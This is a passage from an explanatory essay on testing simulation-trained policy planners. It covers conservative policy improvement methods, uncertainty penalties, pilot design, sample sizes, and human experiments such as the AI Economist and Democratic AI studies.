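The researchers also limited how far the candidate could move from the old policy by blending the two. With an equal blend (α = 0.5), an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70% under the new one. The program chose α by cross-validation, optimizing on part of the data and scoring on the rest. On a standard control problem, the strictest version of the method could improve the policy with 900 recorded runs without blending, or 400 with it.

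Reweighting, like the overlap ratio, can't fill gaps in the data. If the tax rate has always been 30%, the data contains no records of a 35% rate. When runs are long, a few of them can also dominate the estimate. For example, if the new policy doubles the probability of each of ten actions in a recorded run, that run gets a weight of 1,024. The method is better suited to decisions that officials make about many individuals, such as which tax returns to audit.

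Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the planner change only the decisions for which there are enough data:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) if the data contain action a in state s fewer than N times

Suppose an employment office sends 50% of a group of jobseekers on courses, helps 30% with applications and gives 20% a wage subsidy. If the office has too few records of subsidies, the new policy must keep giving them to 20% of the group. It can move the other 80% to either courses or application help, whichever works better in the data.

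With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's real value falls short of the old one's by at most

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) log(2xk2^x / δ)] − G

Here V is the largest possible total score, x the number of states, k the number of actions, and G the gain predicted by a model fitted to the data. With ten states, five actions, V = 10, γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and a predicted gain of 1, N must be about 4.65 million to rule out a loss. In practice, Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune. In their experiments on 100,000 separately drawn datasets, the method did better than existing ones on average and in the worst cases.

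A sharp cutoff at N observations (for example, 100) treats 99 and 101 very differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the cutoff with a rule that allows larger changes where the uncertainty is smaller. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the old policy has to be estimated from the data. This would be useful where officials follow habits that nobody has written down.

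### Penalizing uncertainty

MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, lets the planner go anywhere but subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the total penalty is at least as large as the model's overestimate of a policy's value, the penalized score can't exceed the policy's real value. In that case, a policy whose penalized score is higher than the observed welfare of the status quo is a real improvement. MOReL's dead ends are a harsher version of the same idea.

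Unlike a limit on distance, an uncertainty penalty allows a distant policy that the data cover well, such as a 60% tax rate that a comparable country has charged for years. But the planner can exploit anywhere u is too small. In the tax example, models that all used a constant exponent gave similar predictions for an 80% rate, so a penalty based on the differences between their predictions would do little to keep the planner from choosing it. A limit on distance doesn't depend on the simulator to detect its own errors.

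Formal safety tests for such penalties can also be too strict to use. When Laroche and colleagues tried a method that penalizes rarely observed actions, its safety test rejected the new policy every time.

### Penalizing changes in the states people reach

A small change in what a government does can greatly change people's circumstances over time. Suppose each rural clinic has a 1% chance each month of being closed by the health authority, which never reopens one. Raising this to 2% changes the monthly decision very little, but after 100 months only 13% of the clinics are still open, compared with 37% under the old policy.

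Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize differences in how often each state occurs. They study proxy scores that correlate with the true score under a base policy, which here would be the status quo. If that correlation is r, they prove that

true gain / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of w − 1 under the new policy, where w is the overlap ratio from the calibrated-range check, with frequencies under the old policy in place of those in the data. If the new policy reaches a state that never occurs under the old one, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

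For the policy in the earlier example that reversed the proportions of high and low unemployment, χ² is 7.1. With r = 0.8, the bound guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.6 standard deviations.

The bound suggests that the planner should maximize

proxy score − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²)

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty based only on differences in action probabilities can provide such a guarantee in general.

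Both kinds of penalty were tested in a simulated epidemic, where the planner sets the level of lockdown. The base policy imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones. The true score includes the political cost of some decisions, which the proxy score leaves out. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. The KL divergence penalizes rare states less heavily than χ² does.

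| Training method | True score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 |
| Proxy score, no penalty | −29.57 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −12.29 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −11.17 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −11.73 |
| χ² penalty on states | −10.68 |
| KL penalty on states | −10.24 |
| Training on the true score | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the planner produced much worse outcomes than the base policy. Penalizing actions prevented this harm without clearly improving on the base policy, while penalizing states improved on it modestly. Both results use the penalty strengths that gave the best true score, which a government can't see.

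The experiment also used a wrong objective in a correct simulation of people. If the agent model is wrong, the simulator may mispredict which states a policy leads to, as it did at the 80% tax rate, and then χ² will be wrong too. The auditor can at least compare the simulated states with those observed under the status quo.

### Choosing the strength of the anchor

The last part of the move to the planner's policy usually adds little simulated welfare, because the score flattens near its peak. If the peak is a parabola, moving a fraction α of the way achieves 2α − α² of the simulated gain, so moving halfway achieves 75%. In the tax example, stopping at 40% achieves most of the gain attainable in reality.

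To choose a stopping point, the auditor can plot the simulated gain at several distances from the status quo. At each distance, the auditor also recalculates the gain after replacing every behavioural assumption that lacks evidence there. Suppose the planner's policy has a simulated gain of 8:

| Share of the way | Simulated gain | Gain with untested assumptions replaced | Simulated gain added by this step | Amount that depends on untested behaviour |
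|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Almost all of the gain up to 25% is supported by evidence. The step from 25% to 50% adds 2.5, but 1.7 of that depends on untested behaviour. Each step beyond 50% would reduce welfare under the alternative assumptions. A cautious government would stop at 25%, and one willing to accept more risk might go to 50%.

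A penalty that is too weak can do far more harm than one that is too strong. In the epidemic experiment, the median run with a KL penalty on states scored better than the base policy at every strength from 0.012 to 1.2. At 0.006, the median score was −58.08, much worse than with no penalty, although the runs varied widely. A government that can't tell at what strength performance will drop like this should choose a penalty well above the weakest one that seems to work.

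### The status quo objection

The main objection to anchoring is that it entrenches a bad status quo. If the current tax system is unjust, a rule that penalizes departures from it protects the injustice, and the planner will never find a much better system that is very different from the current one. In the epidemic experiment, the best anchored policy achieved only 21% of the improvement from training on the true score. But the best anchored policies achieved about 84% of that improvement in a traffic simulation and 86% in a simulation of insulin treatment.

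Supporters of anchoring can reply that many small steps add up to a large change. After each step, the government measures the real outcome, and the new policy becomes the status quo. The new data extend the calibrated range, so the government has better evidence for the next step. In the tax example, steps of ten points would take the rate to 50%, the best in reality. If the government then tried 60%, revenue would fall, and it would know that it had gone too far.

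Thomas and colleagues found evidence for this in their control problem. With 200 recorded runs from the initial policy, a single update reached a score of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program updated the policy repeatedly and collected new runs under each version, it reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same total number of runs. The improved policies produced data from the region where even better policies could be found.

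The risk of accepting a bad policy also accumulates over repeated steps. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* limited the chance of accepting at least one bad policy to 2δ over any number of steps, where δ is the limit for each step. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k steps. With a 5% limit per step, the limit after ten steps is 50%. Keeping the ten-step limit at 5% requires a limit of 0.5% per step, which takes more data.

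Small steps can also take too long. In the conservative policy iteration example, each step guarantees a gain of only 0.00125, so closing a gap of 1 could take 800 steps. A government that changed its tax law once a year would need larger steps than the theorem covers. It couldn't take very small steps anyway, because their effects would be too small to measure in the field.

The reply fails for reforms that work only as a whole. Suppose a government wants to merge five benefit programmes into one system. Moving each programme costs 1, and the government saves 10 only when all five have moved and it can shut down the old systems. The complete reform gains 5, but each of the first four steps loses 1. A government that reverses any step that produces a loss would give up after the first. Similarly, no country can switch from driving on the left to driving on the right by moving a tenth of its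 traffic at a time.

Even without a strict threshold, a search by small steps can stall. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state problem in which a policy improves its behaviour in one state and therefore visits the other less often. The share of time in the second state falls from 20% to as little as 0.00001%, so the policy has almost no chance to learn the better behaviour there, and its score stays flat for a very long time.

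Their remedy is to start some runs in states that the current policy rarely reaches. A planner can easily do this in a simulator, but the simulator has the least data on those states. For an all-or-nothing reform, a government needs evidence from a place that has already made the whole change, or it must try the whole reform in one region. It should also decide beforehand to judge the result only once the reform is complete.

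Changing a policy in small steps is slow, and it can also be dangerous if one of the steps crosses a threshold. Suppose firms tolerate a gradually rising tax until several large employers leave and their suppliers follow. Every earlier step would have looked safe, and lowering the tax again might not bring the firms back. Measuring the effects of each step protects the public only if the government can notice the harm in time and undo it.

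## Testing the policy on people before adopting it

A government that changes policy in small steps learns from each step, but only after imposing it on everybody. In a pilot, it first applies the new policy to a limited number of people and compares them with people still under the old one. This is the first of the checks in which the government observes how people respond to the policy itself.

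Researchers have tested several simulation-trained policies on people, in online games played for small sums of money. These games are far from field trials. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, June 2025) reviews the use of neural networks to design taxes, auctions and redistribution rules. It describes this research as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and notes that the people doing it don't consider such policies ready for real use.

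### The AI Economist's tax with human players

Zheng and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in the 2020 version of their paper. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four to play the AI Economist's game. Each session had four rounds, with a different tax system in each: no tax, the U.S. federal schedule, the Saez tax and a schedule taken from a trained planner. The order was random. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, made up of $5 and a bonus that depended on their utility.

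In 51 games with 58 people, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. In a separate batch of 60 games with 51 people, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on the welfare measure that gives poorer players more weight.

In the same paper's simulations, learned taxes had beaten the Saez tax by 16% on equality times productivity. They showed no such advantage with people, but the comparison is not exact because the simulated planner changed its rates from year to year, while the human players faced one fixed schedule. In simulation, that schedule had been merely competitive with the Saez tax.

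The researchers also had to remove trade from the game because they found no trading interface that people could use well enough. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a tax on the best builder lowers the incomes of people who sell materials, as it does in the simulation. They stopped counting moving and gathering as labour, and divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the agents. Some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

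Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of bad connections or inactive players. Such a rule can favour a tax that discourages work, just as leaving crashed runs out of a simulator's average can favour a policy that causes crashes. Excluding games based on recorded disconnections would have been safer.

### A redistribution rule that people voted on

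In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes. In their game, four players receive coins in every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10. The planner learned on "virtual players", neural networks trained to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games.

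The learned rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives everything does well. It returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

New players then tried the learned rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each and voted for one of them. The vote affected their earnings, because each rule's chance of being used in the final paid rounds equalled its share of the group's votes.

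| Rival rule | Votes | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 776 | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus 60% | 740 | 60.8% |
| Shares proportional to the fraction of coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule learned from rational simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers fixed the sample sizes in advance and did not stop early. They correctly predicted from their simulation that the rival rule in the third comparison would be the hardest to beat, so they recruited more people for that comparison. When the players' coins were most unequal, the learned rule won only 47.4% of the votes against this rival, with no reliable difference between the two rules.

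For the fourth comparison, which is the most relevant to simulator exploits, the researchers trained a second planner in the same way, but on simulated players that each learned to maximize their own winnings. When players had unequal amounts, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, who held three of the four votes. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. Most people rejected the policy that this planner had found by assuming rational citizens.

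With equal coins, the two learned rules did about equally well. A pilot limited to people with similar incomes would have missed the problem.

For the last comparison, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees rewarded poorer players too little for contributing a large part of what they had.

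### A shared resource and a simple rule

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports four further experiments, with 4,952 participants in the final dataset. Here the planner hands out resources from a pool of 200 units. Each of four players keeps part of what they receive and returns the rest, which grows by 40% when returned. The pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it reaches zero. The planner's objective is to maximize the total that players keep, which requires them to return enough to sustain the pool.

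In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each of four rules. When the planner gave everyone equal shares, players usually stopped returning resources and the pool ran out. When it gave shares proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four players still active. The learned planner excluded such players only briefly. Under it, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and inequality was lower, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

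The virtual players' predictions closely matched these results, although the researchers had trained them only on games with simple rules. So in this game, the virtual players still imitated people well under a policy outside the range they were calibrated on.

The researchers next looked for a simple rule that would do what the learned planner did. If the pool holds R units, the rule divides a fraction

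w = (R/200)^22

equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. With 180 units in the pool, it divides only 10% equally. With 190 units, the share is 32%, and with a full pool it is 100%. In the second experiment, this rule produced about as much total surplus as the learned planner, with less inequality.

Retraining the planner on data from 453 more groups led it to produce slightly more surplus than the simple rule in the third experiment, again with more inequality. Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. But they had been given a full explanation of the simple rule and told only the learned planner's goal, so the experiment can't separate their opinion of the rule from the effect of the explanation.

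In all of these experiments, the simulator contained the exact rules of the game, so it could be wrong only about how people would play. A government's tax simulator can also be wrong about employers, prices and tax collection. The players risked only a few pounds or dollars and played for less than an hour. The results are good evidence that a planner can learn from imitations of people, but weak evidence about how any national tax would perform.

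### Why data from the current policy are not enough

A government might hope to avoid a pilot by refitting its simulator to new data every year. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyse when this works. They consider an operator who uses a simulator to run many similar units, such as shops. The simulator was accurate when fitted, but conditions have since changed.

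Refitting detects the change if it affects the results of actions the operator is taking. If it affects only an untried action, the new data look like the old data, and the simulator keeps its outdated prediction. In the paper's example, an operator always chooses option A, while the untried option B improves by D in every period in which the operator uses A. If B overtakes A in period T₀ and the last period is T, the operator loses at least

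D × [((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − 1/4]

compared with the best plan.

Suppose an employment office sends every jobseeker on a course instead of offering a wage subsidy. The subsidy starts out worse than the course by 10 but improves by 1 for every month of courses. Over 50 months, the best plan is to switch in month 30, when the subsidy is better by 20. Keeping that advantage for the remaining 20 months gains 400. An office that refits its simulator every month but sees only data on courses never switches, so it loses that 400. If twice as much time remained after the subsidy overtook the courses, the loss would be four times as large.

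An error that was in the simulator from the start is just as hard to see. To find such errors, the operator must try actions that currently look worse, and those actions will do worse if the simulator was right. Parikh and colleagues limit the loss with a budget. At regular reviews, the operator uses the simulator to estimate how much welfare or profit a randomized experiment on some of the units would sacrifice, and runs only experiments that fit the budget.

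A small budget also limits what the experiments can detect. Suppose that each trial of the untried action costs at least p when nothing has changed, and the simulator estimates that cost correctly. Over k reviews with a budget of C each, the probability of detecting a real change can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most kC/p. With five reviews, a budget of 10 per review, a cost of 100 per trial and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator has at most a 55% chance of detecting the change.

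Experiments can be better than refitting in two situations. The first is when the change is over, but the available data fit several explanations that lead to different policies, and the refitted simulator uses a wrong one. The second is when the change continues and refitting lags behind it. If every explanation that fits the data leads to the same policy, an experiment takes resources without improving the policy.

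Parikh and colleagues tested this on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. In the hardest case, unsold stock was expensive and demand rose widely, but current sales did not directly show the rise. Budgeted experiments then had a median gain of 72% over an unchanged policy, compared with 51% for refitting. Refitting helped only because the model used visible sales to infer how many machines had low, medium or high demand. The difference between the medians overstates the experiments' usual advantage, because their lead reached 21 points at one of the five speeds of change but was at most 5 points at three others.

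Refitting did best when demand rose at only a few machines. No method gained more than a few percent when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes did a lot of harm and nothing had changed, the experiments reduced the total value by about 2%, while methods that explored freely on all machines reduced it by 16% to 96%.

Using simulated gains to choose where to experiment worked no better than choosing at random. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for estimating its cost. A government could use its simulator for the same two purposes and choose the pilot regions at random.

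These results come from theory and one simulated business. They assume that what happens at one unit doesn't affect the others, which may nearly hold for vending machines but doesn't hold for people who compete for the same jobs.

### Designing the pilot

The pilot should randomly assign people to at least three groups: one under the status quo, one under the optimized policy and one under a simple rule that imitates the policy's main features. Koster and colleagues included a simple rule in their second experiment, and this one line of arithmetic also achieved the neural network's gain. Without it, they could have credited that gain to the network alone.

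Before the pilot starts, the auditor should publish the outcome measures, the planned analysis and the simulator's predictions for each group. The predictions should cover both welfare and the behaviour expected to raise it, such as hours worked and income declared. If welfare rises as predicted but people work less when they were predicted to work more, the gain came from something the simulator doesn't explain, and there is little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

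The analysis should include everyone the auditor assigned to a group, even those who leave. In the shared-resource experiments, the researchers discarded about 10% of games because a player had dropped out. Excluding such games could make a rule that causes people to quit look better than it is.

The chance of entering each group should also stay fixed. Parikh and colleagues show that simple averages are generally biased when the auditor sends more people to whichever policy is doing best. The auditor would then have to weight each result by the inverse of that person's probability of assignment.

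To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people.

| True difference between two groups, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

The auditor should calculate the pilot's size from the gain that remains after correcting for selection and model error. If the planner predicts a gain of 0.2, the formula gives 400 people per group, but if the corrected gain is 0.1, the pilot needs 1,600 per group.

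A pilot with 400 people per group would detect a true gain of 0.1 only about 29% of the time. An estimate would have to reach 0.14 to be significant, so any significant estimate would overstate that gain by at least 39%. With 1,600 people per group, the standard error is 0.035, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.1 from both zero and the planner's prediction of 0.2.

The comparison with the simple rule may need even more people. If the simple rule achieves half of the 0.1 gain, the two policies differ by only 0.05, which takes about 6,300 people per group to detect. A government that can't run a trial that large could decide beforehand to adopt the simple rule unless the optimized policy is clearly better.

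### Effects that a small pilot misses

A policy can also affect people outside the treated group. Suppose a tax credit encourages people to look for work, but the number of jobs in their towns changes little. The government gives the credit to nobody in some towns, to a random half of residents in others, and to everyone in the rest.

| Share of residents with the credit | Employed, with the credit | Employed, without the credit | Employed, whole town |
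|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 66% | 57% | 61.5% |
| 100% | 62% | – | 62% |

A pilot that compared individuals in the half-treated towns would show a gain of 9 points. But some people with the credit took jobs that others would have had, so employment in those towns rose by only 1.5 points. Giving the credit to everyone raises employment by 2 points.

A cluster design assigns whole towns to one policy or the other. Comparing the fully treated towns with the untreated ones gives the correct gain of 2 points. A saturation design also varies the share of people treated in each town, as in the table. This reveals the spillover, a fall of 3 points among people without the credit.

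Both designs need many more people, because residents of the same town resemble each other. With m people measured in each town and a correlation of ρ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. A cluster design then needs about 5,400 people per group, spread over about 110 towns, to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. Measuring every resident would reduce the number of towns only to about 80 per group.

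Neither design measures effects that cross town boundaries, such as changes in national prices or interest rates. Some effects also appear only above a certain scale. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, whose adoption jumps once enough people have one. A pilot below such a threshold could find no effect even if the policy would have a large effect nationwide.

People may also take longer to adapt than the pilot lasts. In the fourth shared-resource experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, some under the retrained planner and others under the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, players' total surplus rose under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. A one-game pilot would have found the difference but understated it. Adaptation can also reduce a policy's benefit, for instance as taxpayers learn to avoid a new tax.

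People behave differently under a rule they expect to end. If a pilot cuts the top tax rate for two years, high earners can move income into those years, so the cut appears to increase earnings by more than a permanent one would. If the pilot raises the rate for two years, few people will emigrate to avoid it, so the pilot understates the long-term loss from emigration. To measure this effect, a government can guarantee the new rate for two years to some participants and for ten years to others, chosen at random, and compare their behaviour in the first two years. Even a ten-year guarantee is not permanent, but a large difference between the groups would show that a short pilot is a poor guide to a permanent policy.

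Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that participants who know their behaviour will help shape a policy may try to influence it. One taxpayer among thousands has little power to do this, but a large employer could affect the result considerably by threatening layoffs during a pilot.

Data from a pilot can improve the simulator because they record how people act under the new policy. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method, HCMD-zero, that uses this kind of data. It starts with a random redistribution rule. In each cycle, it collects votes from new participants who experience the current rule, trains virtual players on their behaviour, and uses those players to train a better rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. A government that retrains its planner on pilot data likewise needs a new pilot for the resulting policy, because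 the first pilot tested a different one.

### Rollback rules and ethical limits

The government should decide before the pilot who can stop it, on which measures and at what threshold. Suppose the auditor checks once, after collecting data on 400 people in each group, and stops the pilot if the optimized policy is doing worse than the status quo by more than 0.1 standard deviations. This rule would stop the pilot 8% of the time if the policy had no effect, and 92% of the time if it were 0.2 standard deviations worse than the status quo. Checking every month raises both figures, so the auditor should calculate them for the whole schedule of checks. A fairly high rate of false alarms is acceptable because losing time to a needless stop is less serious than harming participants by missing a necessary one.

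The thresholds should apply to separate groups of people as well as to the average. Koster and colleagues trained their planner to win a majority, and they acknowledge that this method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. A tax that helps 90% of participants could pass a test on the average while it pushes the other 10% into debt.

Restoring the old rule after a pilot may not restore people's circumstances, because someone who gave up a job or sold a house can't easily reverse that decision. Policies that could do such damage should start with smaller changes. The government can also compensate participants, but refunding each person's actual losses removes the incentives the pilot is meant to measure. A fixed payment to everyone in all groups, set in advance, avoids this.

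Rollback rules remain useful after adoption. If the government keeps the old policy in a few randomly chosen regions, it can see whether the new policy's gain lasts and roll the policy back if it doesn't.

Consent is harder to obtain for a tax pilot than for a game. The players in Koster and colleagues' study gave informed consent, and an ethics committee, run within DeepMind but chaired by outside academics, approved the study. A government can't let people choose their tax system in a pilot, because those who expected to gain would volunteer and the results would apply only to them. A compulsory pilot therefore needs another source of legitimacy, such as a vote in the legislature. It also shouldn't concentrate the risk on people with the least power to object, such as those who depend on benefits.

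Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and describe their method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to decide on. Zheng and colleagues add that any policy built on economic simulation should rest on code that others can inspect. Participants need more than access to the code. The players in the shared-resource game accepted a manager whose method nobody explained to them, but taxpayers need to know what they will owe if they earn more, so they can plan their work and challenge a wrong bill. If a learned policy is too complicated for taxpayers to work this out, the government should pilot only the simple rule.
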